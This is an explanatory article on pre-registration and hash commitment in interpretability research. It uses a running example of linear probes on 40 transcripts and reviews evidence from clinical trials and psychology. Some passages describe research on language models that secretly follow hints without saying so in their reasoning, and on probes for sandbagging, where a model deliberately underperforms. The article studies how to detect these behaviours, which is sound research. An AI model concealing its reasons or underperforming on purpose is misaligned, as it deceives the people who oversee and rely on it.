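# Pre-registration and hash commitment in interpretability experiments

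## What do pre-registration and hash commitment mean in an interpretability experiment?

Pre-registration means writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and decision rules before anyone has seen its result, in a form that others can check later. Medicine and psychology adopted it because too many published findings rested on analyses that researchers had chosen after looking at the data. Hash commitment is a technique from cryptography that can show that such a plan has not changed. The researcher publishes a short fingerprint of the file containing the plan, keeps the file private, and later reveals it so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

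Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main way of doing this, in which researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and then test the guess. The paper warns that a description of a part is only a candidate until someone has validated it. Pre-registration and hash commitment are used in the testing step to make it harder for a wrong guess to pass.

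### What a claim about a network's insides asserts

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are its activations. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

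A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe at layer 12 predicts well, researchers claim that information about the property can be read from that layer's activations. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes when it introduces the method.

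Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. It is a second, shallow network that rewrites the model's activations as a mix of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number of features as 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the model's activations. The researcher reads the passages on which a feature activates most strongly, labels the feature, and claims that it represents the concept on the label.

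Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. A steering experiment tests a causal claim that adding this direction changes the model's behaviour in a particular way. Researchers often use steering to check a feature's label, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that the standard check tries one feature at one typical strength. In its experiments on two small models, testing other strengths and comparison directions provided information that changed the label.

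In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted input that differs in a controlled way, then copies the activations at one layer from the clean run into the corrupted run. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) defines that layer as causally important for the clean behaviour if the copying restores it.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that write a wrong plus or minus sign mid-calculation. In the five models they tested fully, late layers wrote the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in one of the two tasks. The same subtraction flipped almost none in Phi-4, although its circuit was at the same depth. Researchers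 therefore have to specify in the test plan which kind of claim they are testing, or finding a mechanism will be mistaken for evidence that they can control it.

### Exploring, confirming and keeping a key

An analysis is exploratory if the data it reports on influenced its design in any way. A test is confirmatory if the researcher fixed the hypothesis, the analysis and the success threshold before seeing the data. Nearly every interpretability result begins with exploration, which is fine unless a paper presents it as confirmation.

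Machine learning already has a practice that resembles a confirmatory test. Researchers fit models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and measure the chosen model on a test set. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) write in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that the test set is meant to be "used once and only once". In practice people go back to it, often without meaning to, so they proposed adding a written, time-stamped plan. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers, direction and pass marks on a discovery batch of 1,000 cases, froze the choices in git (software that records every version of a file), and only then scored 2,253 new cases.

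The answer key is the list of correct labels used to score the predictions. In a prediction contest, the organiser keeps it from the contestants. In most interpretability work, the organiser and contestant are the same person, who can easily open the key because it is on the same disk.

A hash is a fingerprint of a file. A public function, usually SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single byte gives a completely different string. Even a trivial edit therefore causes a mismatch, as happened with *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark paper that came with 15 pre-registration documents and a table of their hashes. Nine of the documents matched their hashes, but the other six did not because a placeholder had replaced the author line for anonymous review, although nothing of scientific interest had changed.

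A match therefore shows that two files are identical, but not whether the plan in them is good. It doesn't establish a date either, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that a hash "does not prove when". An answer key is short enough for an outsider to guess its contents and check the guess against the hash, so a proper commitment adds a long random string to the key before hashing.

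### Success threshold, cut-off and AUROC

In this literature, "threshold" can refer to two different numbers. A cut-off sorts individual cases into positive and negative, as when a clinic calls everyone above 38.0 °C feverish. A success threshold sorts the hypothesis into supported or unsupported, as when the clinic's trial plan counts the thermometer as useful if it catches at least 80 per cent of the sick. The pass marks of Agarwal and colleagues are success thresholds. A study can fix either number in advance and leave the other open, so it matters which one "pre-registered threshold" refers to in a given paper.

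A toy case makes the difference concrete. A probe has scored six transcripts. Three are positive, meaning that the behaviour in question really occurred, and they scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The three negatives scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true positive rate is the share of positives that land above the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negatives correctly left below the cut-off:

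balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

| Cut-off | Scores called positive | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.9, 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | all but 0.1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The probe and its scores are the same in every row, but balanced accuracy ranges from 0.67 to 0.83 depending on the cut-off. Someone who picks the cut-off after seeing the labels will pick the one that gives 0.83, and that figure will overstate how well the probe performs.

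The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar engineering) removes the need to choose a single cut-off. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off, from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is the area under that curve. In the toy case, the curve's height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

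You can get the same number more easily by counting pairs, because AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three negatives, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.6. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9. A tie would count as half. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average.

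AUROC is incomplete too, because a figure of 0.89 doesn't determine how to classify a new transcript that scores 0.5. Someone still has to choose a cut-off. A high AUROC is also weak evidence by itself on so small a set. Three positives and three negatives can be ranked in only 20 orders, and seven of those give an AUROC of at least 0.65. With six items, random scores would therefore pass a 0.65 success threshold 35 per cent of the time.

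### The running example: 40 transcripts and 30 layers

Suppose a researcher has 40 transcripts of a language model answering multiple-choice questions, where each prompt contained a hint pointing to one of the answers. In 20 transcripts the model secretly followed the hint, meaning that it gave the hinted answer because of the hint but never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. In the other 20 it did not secretly follow the hint. The researcher has trained linear probes on other transcripts and wants to know whether such a probe can tell the two groups apart. The probe gives each transcript one score and could be applied at any of the model's 30 layers.

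Nobody can see a secret motive, but the answer key can come from the model's behaviour with and without the hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, a preprint on much the same problem, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) put each question to the model both ways. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it picked that option both times, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer against the hint. Aligned cases make the harder test for the 20 negatives, because the final answer matches the hint in both aligned and motivated cases and so can't be used to distinguish them.

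*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a different rule. It kept a case only if the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, and the written reasoning matched no phrase on a list of phrases that refer to a hint. The two rules would produce different keys from the same transcripts, so the labelling rule belongs in the plan along with the layer.

Twenty positives and twenty negatives make 400 pairs, so a success threshold of AUROC 0.65 means the positive must score higher in at least 260 of them. Because the groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, and each transcript whose classification changes moves it by 0.025. The threshold is not unreasonable, since Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes reached 0.65 to 0.82 at telling motivated cases from the rest before the model had written any reasoning. However, those probes were nonlinear, and they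 did better than linear ones in that setting.

Searching thirty layers is also realistic. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong reasoning in nine models of 28 to 80 layers. The best layer was a quarter of the way up in one model and almost at the top in another. A researcher with a new model therefore has no standard layer to use and would naturally try them all. If the researcher does this on the 40 test transcripts and then reports the best layer, the analysis is exploratory.

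### The order of a sealed test

For the 40 transcripts, a sealed test would run like this:

1. **Write the plan.** It names one layer (picked on other data), the probe, the labelling rule, the metric and the success threshold, and says what happens to a transcript that turns out to be unusable.
2. **Seal the plan and the key.** The researcher publishes a commitment to each file. Ideally somebody else made the key and holds it.
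3. **Run the probe** on the 40 transcripts, without the labels.
4. **Freeze the predictions.** The 40 scores go into a file, and the researcher publishes its hash as well.
5. **Open the key.** Anyone can now hash the revealed file and compare.
6. **Score once.** A script from the plan computes the AUROC, and the researcher reports it whether it comes to 0.80 or 0.48.

Freezing the predictions before opening the key matters because a plan always leaves some small detail undecided, and a researcher who can see the labels can decide it in the probe's favour without noticing. This is the step people are most likely to skip, because by then the plan feels like enough protection.

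Studies vary the order a little. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), on how models should handle conflicting sources, used what it calls lockboxes. The system, baselines, data files, scoring code and hypotheses all went into one file with their hashes before the system had produced any output on the test, and the test then ran once. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026), which scored companies' strategies, had no answer key to seal at first. The researchers froze and hashed the main scores before labelling the outcomes. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes the same order for competitions between models. The rules would be public, the problems secret and the entries frozen, and everything would be released afterwards.

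Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, also a preprint without peer review, followed nearly the whole sequence in a probing experiment. It tested whether a language model's activations, just before it picks one of two routes through a small abstract maze, carry information about the route it will not take. Sion generated 4,800 mazes for development and 4,800 for testing, then froze the protocol and 16 trained predictors. Sion ran the model on the test mazes and sealed the activations separately from the answer files. After checking the hashes, Sion scored the predictors in a single 30-second run. The seal relied on procedure and an access log, and Sion says it would not have stopped an administrator.

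The plan required the probe to beat each of four simpler methods by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Sion kept this criterion even though the probe had already done badly on the development mazes, when it would have been tempting to try a different layer or a more lenient metric. On the test, the probe got both mazes right in 2.0 per cent of 293 matched pairs, compared with 19.5 per cent for a method that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. The paper reports that the probe did not meet the criterion, and labels the first follow-up analysis of what went wrong as exploratory.

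## Why can an interpretability result look convincing when nothing is there?

Without a frozen plan like Sion's, a researcher can easily keep trying layers in good faith. A researcher who gets an AUROC of 0.52 at layer 12 can reasonably wonder whether layer 12 was the wrong place to look. If layer 19 then gives 0.68, the researcher can easily think of a reason why the information should be there. But some layer will usually score well even if none of them carries any information about the hint.

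### The best of 30 layers

Suppose the probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels of the 40 transcripts. In each of the 400 pairs of a positive and a negative, the positive is then equally likely to score higher or lower, so the AUROC averages 0.5. Its standard error measures how far it typically strays from that average by chance. The pairs are not independent, because each transcript appears in 20 of them, and one positive that happens to score very high can outscore all 20 negatives. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.5/√400 = 0.025, and an AUROC of 0.65 would be practically impossible.

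The correction is short. A single pair has a variance of 1/4. Two pairs that share a transcript both go the positive's way a third of the time, so their covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each pair shares a transcript with 38 others. That gives:

variance of the AUROC = (1/4 + 38/12) / 400 = 41/4800

standard error = √(41/4800) ≈ 0.092

An AUROC of 0.65 is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors above chance. At one fixed layer, a useless probe exceeds it about 5 per cent of the time. If the researcher tries useless probes at 30 layers and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.65 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. The highest of the 30 scores averages about 0.69, which is within the range of Mirtaheri and Belkin's working probes.

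The layers of a real model all add to the same residual stream, so a probe that scores well by chance at layer 14 will probably do so at layer 15 too. The true inflation is therefore smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. The table shows roughly how much smaller by treating the 30 layers as fewer independent tries.

| Independent tries | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.65 | Average AUROC of the best |
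|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.69 |

Which row fits depends on the model and the probe. The researcher also has choices beyond the layer, and three ways of averaging tokens and two rules for borderline transcripts would turn 30 layers into 180 possible analyses. Even a researcher who runs only one of them can get a convincing false result by looking at the data first and then picking the analysis that seems to suit it.

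### Tokens, features, prompts and judges

A probe needs one list of numbers per transcript, but the model produces one per token, so the researcher has to pick a token or average over several. A deception-probe experiment, which has not been peer reviewed, gives an idea of how much this matters. The researcher trained probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In all five models the probes tended to rank the responses backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. One possible culprit was the format, since the role-playing data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was structured multiple choice. The researcher therefore replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence containing the same answer. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and a separately trained one used only the last four tokens.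 These are the AUROCs for 912 examples on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

A uniform format appears to help the probe when the whole response is averaged, but to hurt it when only the last four tokens are used. The researcher had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model and frozen the protocol before analysing this one. The difference of 0.400 between the two changes (95 per cent interval 0.350 to 0.448) is therefore confirmatory, but only for this model. In an exploratory run on Gemma-2-9B-it, the fixed sentence made almost no difference under whole-response averaging.

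Sparse autoencoders offer many more places to look, because they have thousands of features. Researchers usually rank the features by some score and study the top few. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared such scores with the effect of switching a feature off. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

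They say they picked that example after their main analysis, but the overall figures show the same pattern. Gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations. They correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where it had any effect. Linear probes did so in 17 to 35 per cent. A researcher who tries several ranking scores will therefore get several different shortlists, and each is another chance to find a convincing result by luck.

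In steering experiments, researchers also choose the strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes a feature of Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for the model's habit of remarking that it is only an AI. Without steering, the disclaimer appeared in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity. At a strength of +1000 it never appeared. At +500 the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, which nobody would expect from the label. A paper that reports a single strength could present either result as the effect of steering the feature. The usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, don't settle which strengths are fair to use. They found no problem at some settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal.

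In activation patching, the researcher chooses both the corrupted prompts and the metric. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that some corrupted prompts push activations outside their normal range and produce spurious effects. They also note that the ranking of important components can flip when the researcher measures the effect in probabilities rather than logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

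Even plain accuracy depends on what is averaged. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that pooling accuracy over words, numbers, punctuation and bare spaces can make early and late layers look as if they specialise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the scores researchers use to grade automatically written feature labels also vary with the text corpus, the random sample and the language model that writes the labels.

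Many experiments also use a language model as the judge. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models that researchers had trained to have a known quirk. The researchers decoded tokens from the models' activations, and a Gemini model that had been told the quirk decided which tokens were relevant to it. The paper calls this metric unblinded. A judge that has been told the quirk may mark an ambiguous token as relevant when it otherwise would not. Running the same judge on tokens from a model without the quirk would show how often this happens.

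Exclusions may be the easiest choice to justify after the fact. Suppose the probe ranks the positive above the negative in 248 of the 400 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.62, and one positive scores below all 20 negatives. The researcher rereads that transcript and notices that the model's answer breaks off halfway, which is a defensible reason to drop it. Dropping it also removes 20 pairs that the probe ranked wrongly, which raises the AUROC to 248/380, or 0.653, above the success threshold. The researcher probably would not have reread the transcript if it had scored as expected.

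### Opposite conclusions from the same model

Analysis choices can change the conclusion itself as well as move a number up or down. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preprint, applied thousands of defensible variants of a circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, to one model and one task. Each variant led to a claim about where the circuit was and how many parts it involved. The most common claim, from 41.1 per cent of the variants, was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, was a sparse circuit in the late layers.

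Two variants picked at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time, above the study's pre-registered threshold of 20 per cent for calling the evidence unstable. Some of that disagreement is only about the circuit's size. If you count only disagreements between early, middle and late, the published shares imply a rate of about 57 per cent. That is still bad, because a reader who sees a paper with one analysis can't tell which group it came from.

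Lan and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have happened between research groups. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that each paper was partly right and that the two papers' methods made their results impossible to compare directly.

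Lan and colleagues conclude that interpretability research needs auditing after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers would post failed replications, critiques and partial results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Their position paper offers no evidence that the platform would work, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Such an audit could catch a fragile result once other people have rerun the experiment, but it would have more trouble detecting analyses that the original researchers tried and never mentioned.

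### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. As with the 30 layers, this happened because the analysis tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

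*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers so that it retained nothing from training. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. They found many when they did not correct for multiple tests, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

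The correlations probably would not survive a correction, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick up which words were in the sentence. The probe has found real information, but the network has not learned to represent sentiment.

To deal with this, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researchers trained probes for sentiment on every layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised versions, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is available from the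 words themselves before any layer has processed them.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then tried to use it to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

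The study also included a control that replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. So the metric can detect structure, but it doesn't reliably show whether that structure came from training. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

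In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but kept part of the autoencoder fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One of the three versions could still move its feature directions some way from their random starting point, so the comparison is a little less damning than it sounds.

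They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, yet still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore get a high reconstruction score while missing most of the features.

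*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these faults so far, such as random baselines and limits on how powerful a probe may be, are statistical controls introduced one method at a time. The field therefore already accepts such controls but applies them unevenly. This is the paper's answer to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them.

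### The null control has to search too

A null control runs the same procedure where there is nothing to find. "The same procedure" has to include the search. Suppose the researcher tries 30 layers, finds the best AUROC of 0.69 at layer 19, then shuffles the labels and scores layer 19 again, getting 0.51. The gap looks like strong evidence, but 0.69 was the best of 30 tries and 0.51 was a single try. A useless probe would produce much the same gap. A fair version goes like this:

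1. Shuffle the 40 labels.
2. Score all 30 layers against the shuffled labels and keep only the highest AUROC.
3. Repeat this 200 times.
4. Count how many of the 200 highest scores are at least as high as the real one.

The p-value, which is the chance of doing at least this well if there is nothing to find, is then (1 + count) / 201, where count is the number of the 200 shuffles that match or beat the real result. If nine do, the p-value is 10/201, or just under 0.05. The extra 1 keeps the estimate above zero, but it also makes the estimate coarse when there are few runs. With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

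If the 30 layers were independent, the best real layer would need an AUROC of about 0.77 to pass at the 5 per cent level. Correlated layers would lower that figure, but the researcher doesn't have to estimate by how much, because each shuffle applies one set of labels to all 30 layers and so preserves the correlation between them. The probes were trained on other transcripts, so they can stay fixed. If the researcher had trained them on these 40, they would have to be retrained after every shuffle.

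*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used this kind of control when it searched about 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B for ones that were more active in a certain style of answer. It shuffled the answers 200 times and recorded the largest difference found for any feature each time. To count as real, a feature has to show a larger difference than the largest of about 32,000 produced by chance. This is the right comparison because the search picked the feature from that many candidates.

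Shuffling the labels only guards against luck. In the sandbagging data, a score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946. Nobody knows whether the probes used that clue, but a probe that did would beat the shuffled controls however many times the labels were shuffled, because the clue predicts the real label. A different control is needed to catch this, such as testing within each dataset separately. In that experiment, the opposite effects of the fixed sentence appeared within each dataset, although one had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones.

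### Passing a null control is not enough

Researchers also have to choose which null controls to use. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses three rates to evaluate the tests that researchers rely on to accept or reject a candidate finding. The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass. The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass, which is needed because a test that rejects everything would have a perfect null acceptance rate. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also hold up when a separate experiment tests something they imply.

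A test can accept most of the null candidates it is given. One experiment fitted a map from the activations of one Pythia model to those of another, and accepted the map if either the score for its predictions or CKA, a standard similarity score, exceeded 0.5. But CKA compares the two sets of activations and ignores the map, so rotating the map at random ruined its predictions but left CKA at 0.61. The test accepted 12 of 20 null candidates. Another test changed one model's activations, used the map to carry the change to the second model, and checked whether the second model's output shifted in the same way. It rejected all 20 nulls and accepted all four genuine maps.

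Another experiment had the opposite outcome. The researchers labelled each autoencoder feature with the token that was most over-represented as the next token in the text when the feature was active. They accepted the label if that token came next more than four times as often as its overall frequency would predict. All 16 null features failed this test. Many of the accepted labels still failed a second test, although the usual reading of the null result is that they should be safe. When the researchers removed each accepted feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting the labelled token in particular for 45 per cent of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5 per cent of matched control features.

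The labels clearly carry information, but more than half of them failed this check. Some of the failures may be due to problems with the check, because in the two larger-model settings it often failed to give the expected result even for directions constructed to affect the token. Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65 per cent of the labels, and neither intervention supported 30 per cent.

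The paper's appendices list what the researchers changed along the way. In the map experiment, the first three null candidates gave a null acceptance rate of zero. The researchers judged them too weak and eventually replaced them all, and the rate rose to 0.6. This was probably the right decision, because stronger nulls make a better test, but the researchers made it after seeing a result, and it produced the paper's headline finding about similarity scores. In the other experiment, the researchers acknowledge that rejecting the 16 null features proved little, because none scored above 1.2 on a test with a pass mark of 4.

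The researchers had even frozen a specification for the feature experiment on 1 September 2026. The first run gave 46 per cent support for the selected features and 7 per cent for the controls, a difference of 39 percentage points. The researchers then revised the pipeline in seven ways, including how they defined a feature's concept, how they removed a feature and how many controls they used. The difference rose to 45 percentage points.

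One of the revisions applied the specification's existing rule for excluding features whose token was too rare in the test text. Of the 191 features removed, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Counting the 191 as failures would have given 31 per cent instead of 45. The paper reports all of this, and the conclusion holds in every version, but the 39-point difference is closest to the frozen plan, and the 45 per cent figure is better treated as exploratory.

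A null control can repeat a search only if the researcher has a complete record of it. A script can repeat a search over 30 layers and three ways of averaging tokens, but not the decisions that were never recorded, such as excluding a low-scoring transcript after rereading it or dropping an unpromising metric before coding it. A plan written beforehand rules these decisions out, or at least makes them visible as deviations. In the 40-transcript example, naming one layer in advance keeps the chance of a false success at about 5 per cent, so the researcher doesn't have to work out how many independent tries 30 layers amount to. The plan has to name the null controls too, or the researcher can keep trying different ones until the probe passes.

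## Does pre-registration improve research where it has been tried?

Naming one layer in advance keeps a useless probe's chance of success at about 5 per cent, but only if the researcher sticks to the plan and reports the result either way. Most of the evidence on how often researchers do both comes from medicine and psychology. None of the comparisons below randomly assigned studies to registration, so their results could have other explanations.

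### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, each funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure used to decide whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

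Researchers who register a trial have to name its primary outcome. The best evidence that this mattered is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, which is not far below the earlier rate.

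Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments probably doesn't explain it. Industry funding was very common in the later trials, but that should have made positive results more common. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. They therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop.

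The dates are another reason for caution. According to *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started in the 1990s. "Registered" here means registered before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. An entry made that late doesn't show that the researchers chose the outcome before seeing any data. Null results, meaning no significant effect, are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120.

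### Accepting a paper before its results exist

In a registered report, peer review starts before the experiment. Authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a journal. If the reviewers approve, usually after some revision, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. The authors then do the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check it against the plan, but they can't object to methods that were already approved or reject the paper because the result is disappointing. Authors may add exploratory analyses if they label them.

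The promise to publish addresses publication bias, which a plan alone can't fix. Suppose 100 research groups each register one test of a different useless probe, with a named layer and a success threshold of 0.65, and all follow their plans. About five will pass by luck. If journals accept only those five papers, every published conclusion will be false even though no one cheated. Under the registered-report system, the journals would have to publish the other 95 as well.

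Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, but only 151 of the 274 claims (55 per cent) replicated with a significant result matching the original. Many of the positive results in ordinary journals must therefore come from luck, selection or effects much smaller than the papers reported.

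The registered-report format may not explain the whole gap between 96 and 44 per cent. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 version of the comparison with slightly fewer papers, counted replications separately. Of its 68 registered reports, 42 were replications, while none of the ordinary papers were, and replications of shaky findings often fail. Among the 26 registered reports that asked new questions, 54 per cent had positive results. That is still far below 96 per cent, but the group is very small.

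Chambers and Tzavella suggest two more explanations. Authors may test riskier ideas when they know that the journal will publish their paper whatever the results, and the format may attract authors who were already careful. They propose comparing registered and ordinary papers by the same people, which would control for the second explanation.

*Preregistration in practice*, by contrast, suggests that most of the benefit disappears without the promise to publish. It compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for pre-registration with 193 related studies without one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the registered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects, and they contained just as many statistical errors. But they more often included a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs.

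The most likely explanation is that journals still decided whether to publish most of these studies after seeing the results. If so, the promise to publish probably explains much of the difference that Scheel and colleagues found. A reading more favourable to pre-registration is that the power analyses led to larger samples, so the registered studies detected more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives.

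A lower rate of positive results is only an indirect sign of better research, since a badly designed study can also find nothing. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment by Soderberg and colleagues that measured quality more directly, reported in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. In the experiment, 353 scientists rated registered reports and ordinary papers on 19 characteristics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and similarly for novelty and creativity. Raters who were sceptical or neutral about the format showed the same pattern. The experiment hid the format only partially, so some raters may have known which papers were registered reports.

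### How closely researchers follow their plans

A registration restricts an analysis only if the researcher follows it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the studies that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They found 38 plans but had to set 11 aside, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis or the sample size.

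Of the 27 studies that could be checked, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its deviations. Each of the other 24 had at least one deviation that its paper did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Changes like these can raise an AUROC from 0.62 to above a threshold of 0.65.

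Some of the deviations the audit counted were trivial, including apparent typing errors. But Claesen and colleagues did not count a deviation when a plan was too vague to contradict the paper. The journal had not reviewed the plans, and most authors were presumably new to writing them. The audit was exploratory, its scoring scheme changed along the way, and it did not measure whether the deviations altered any conclusions.

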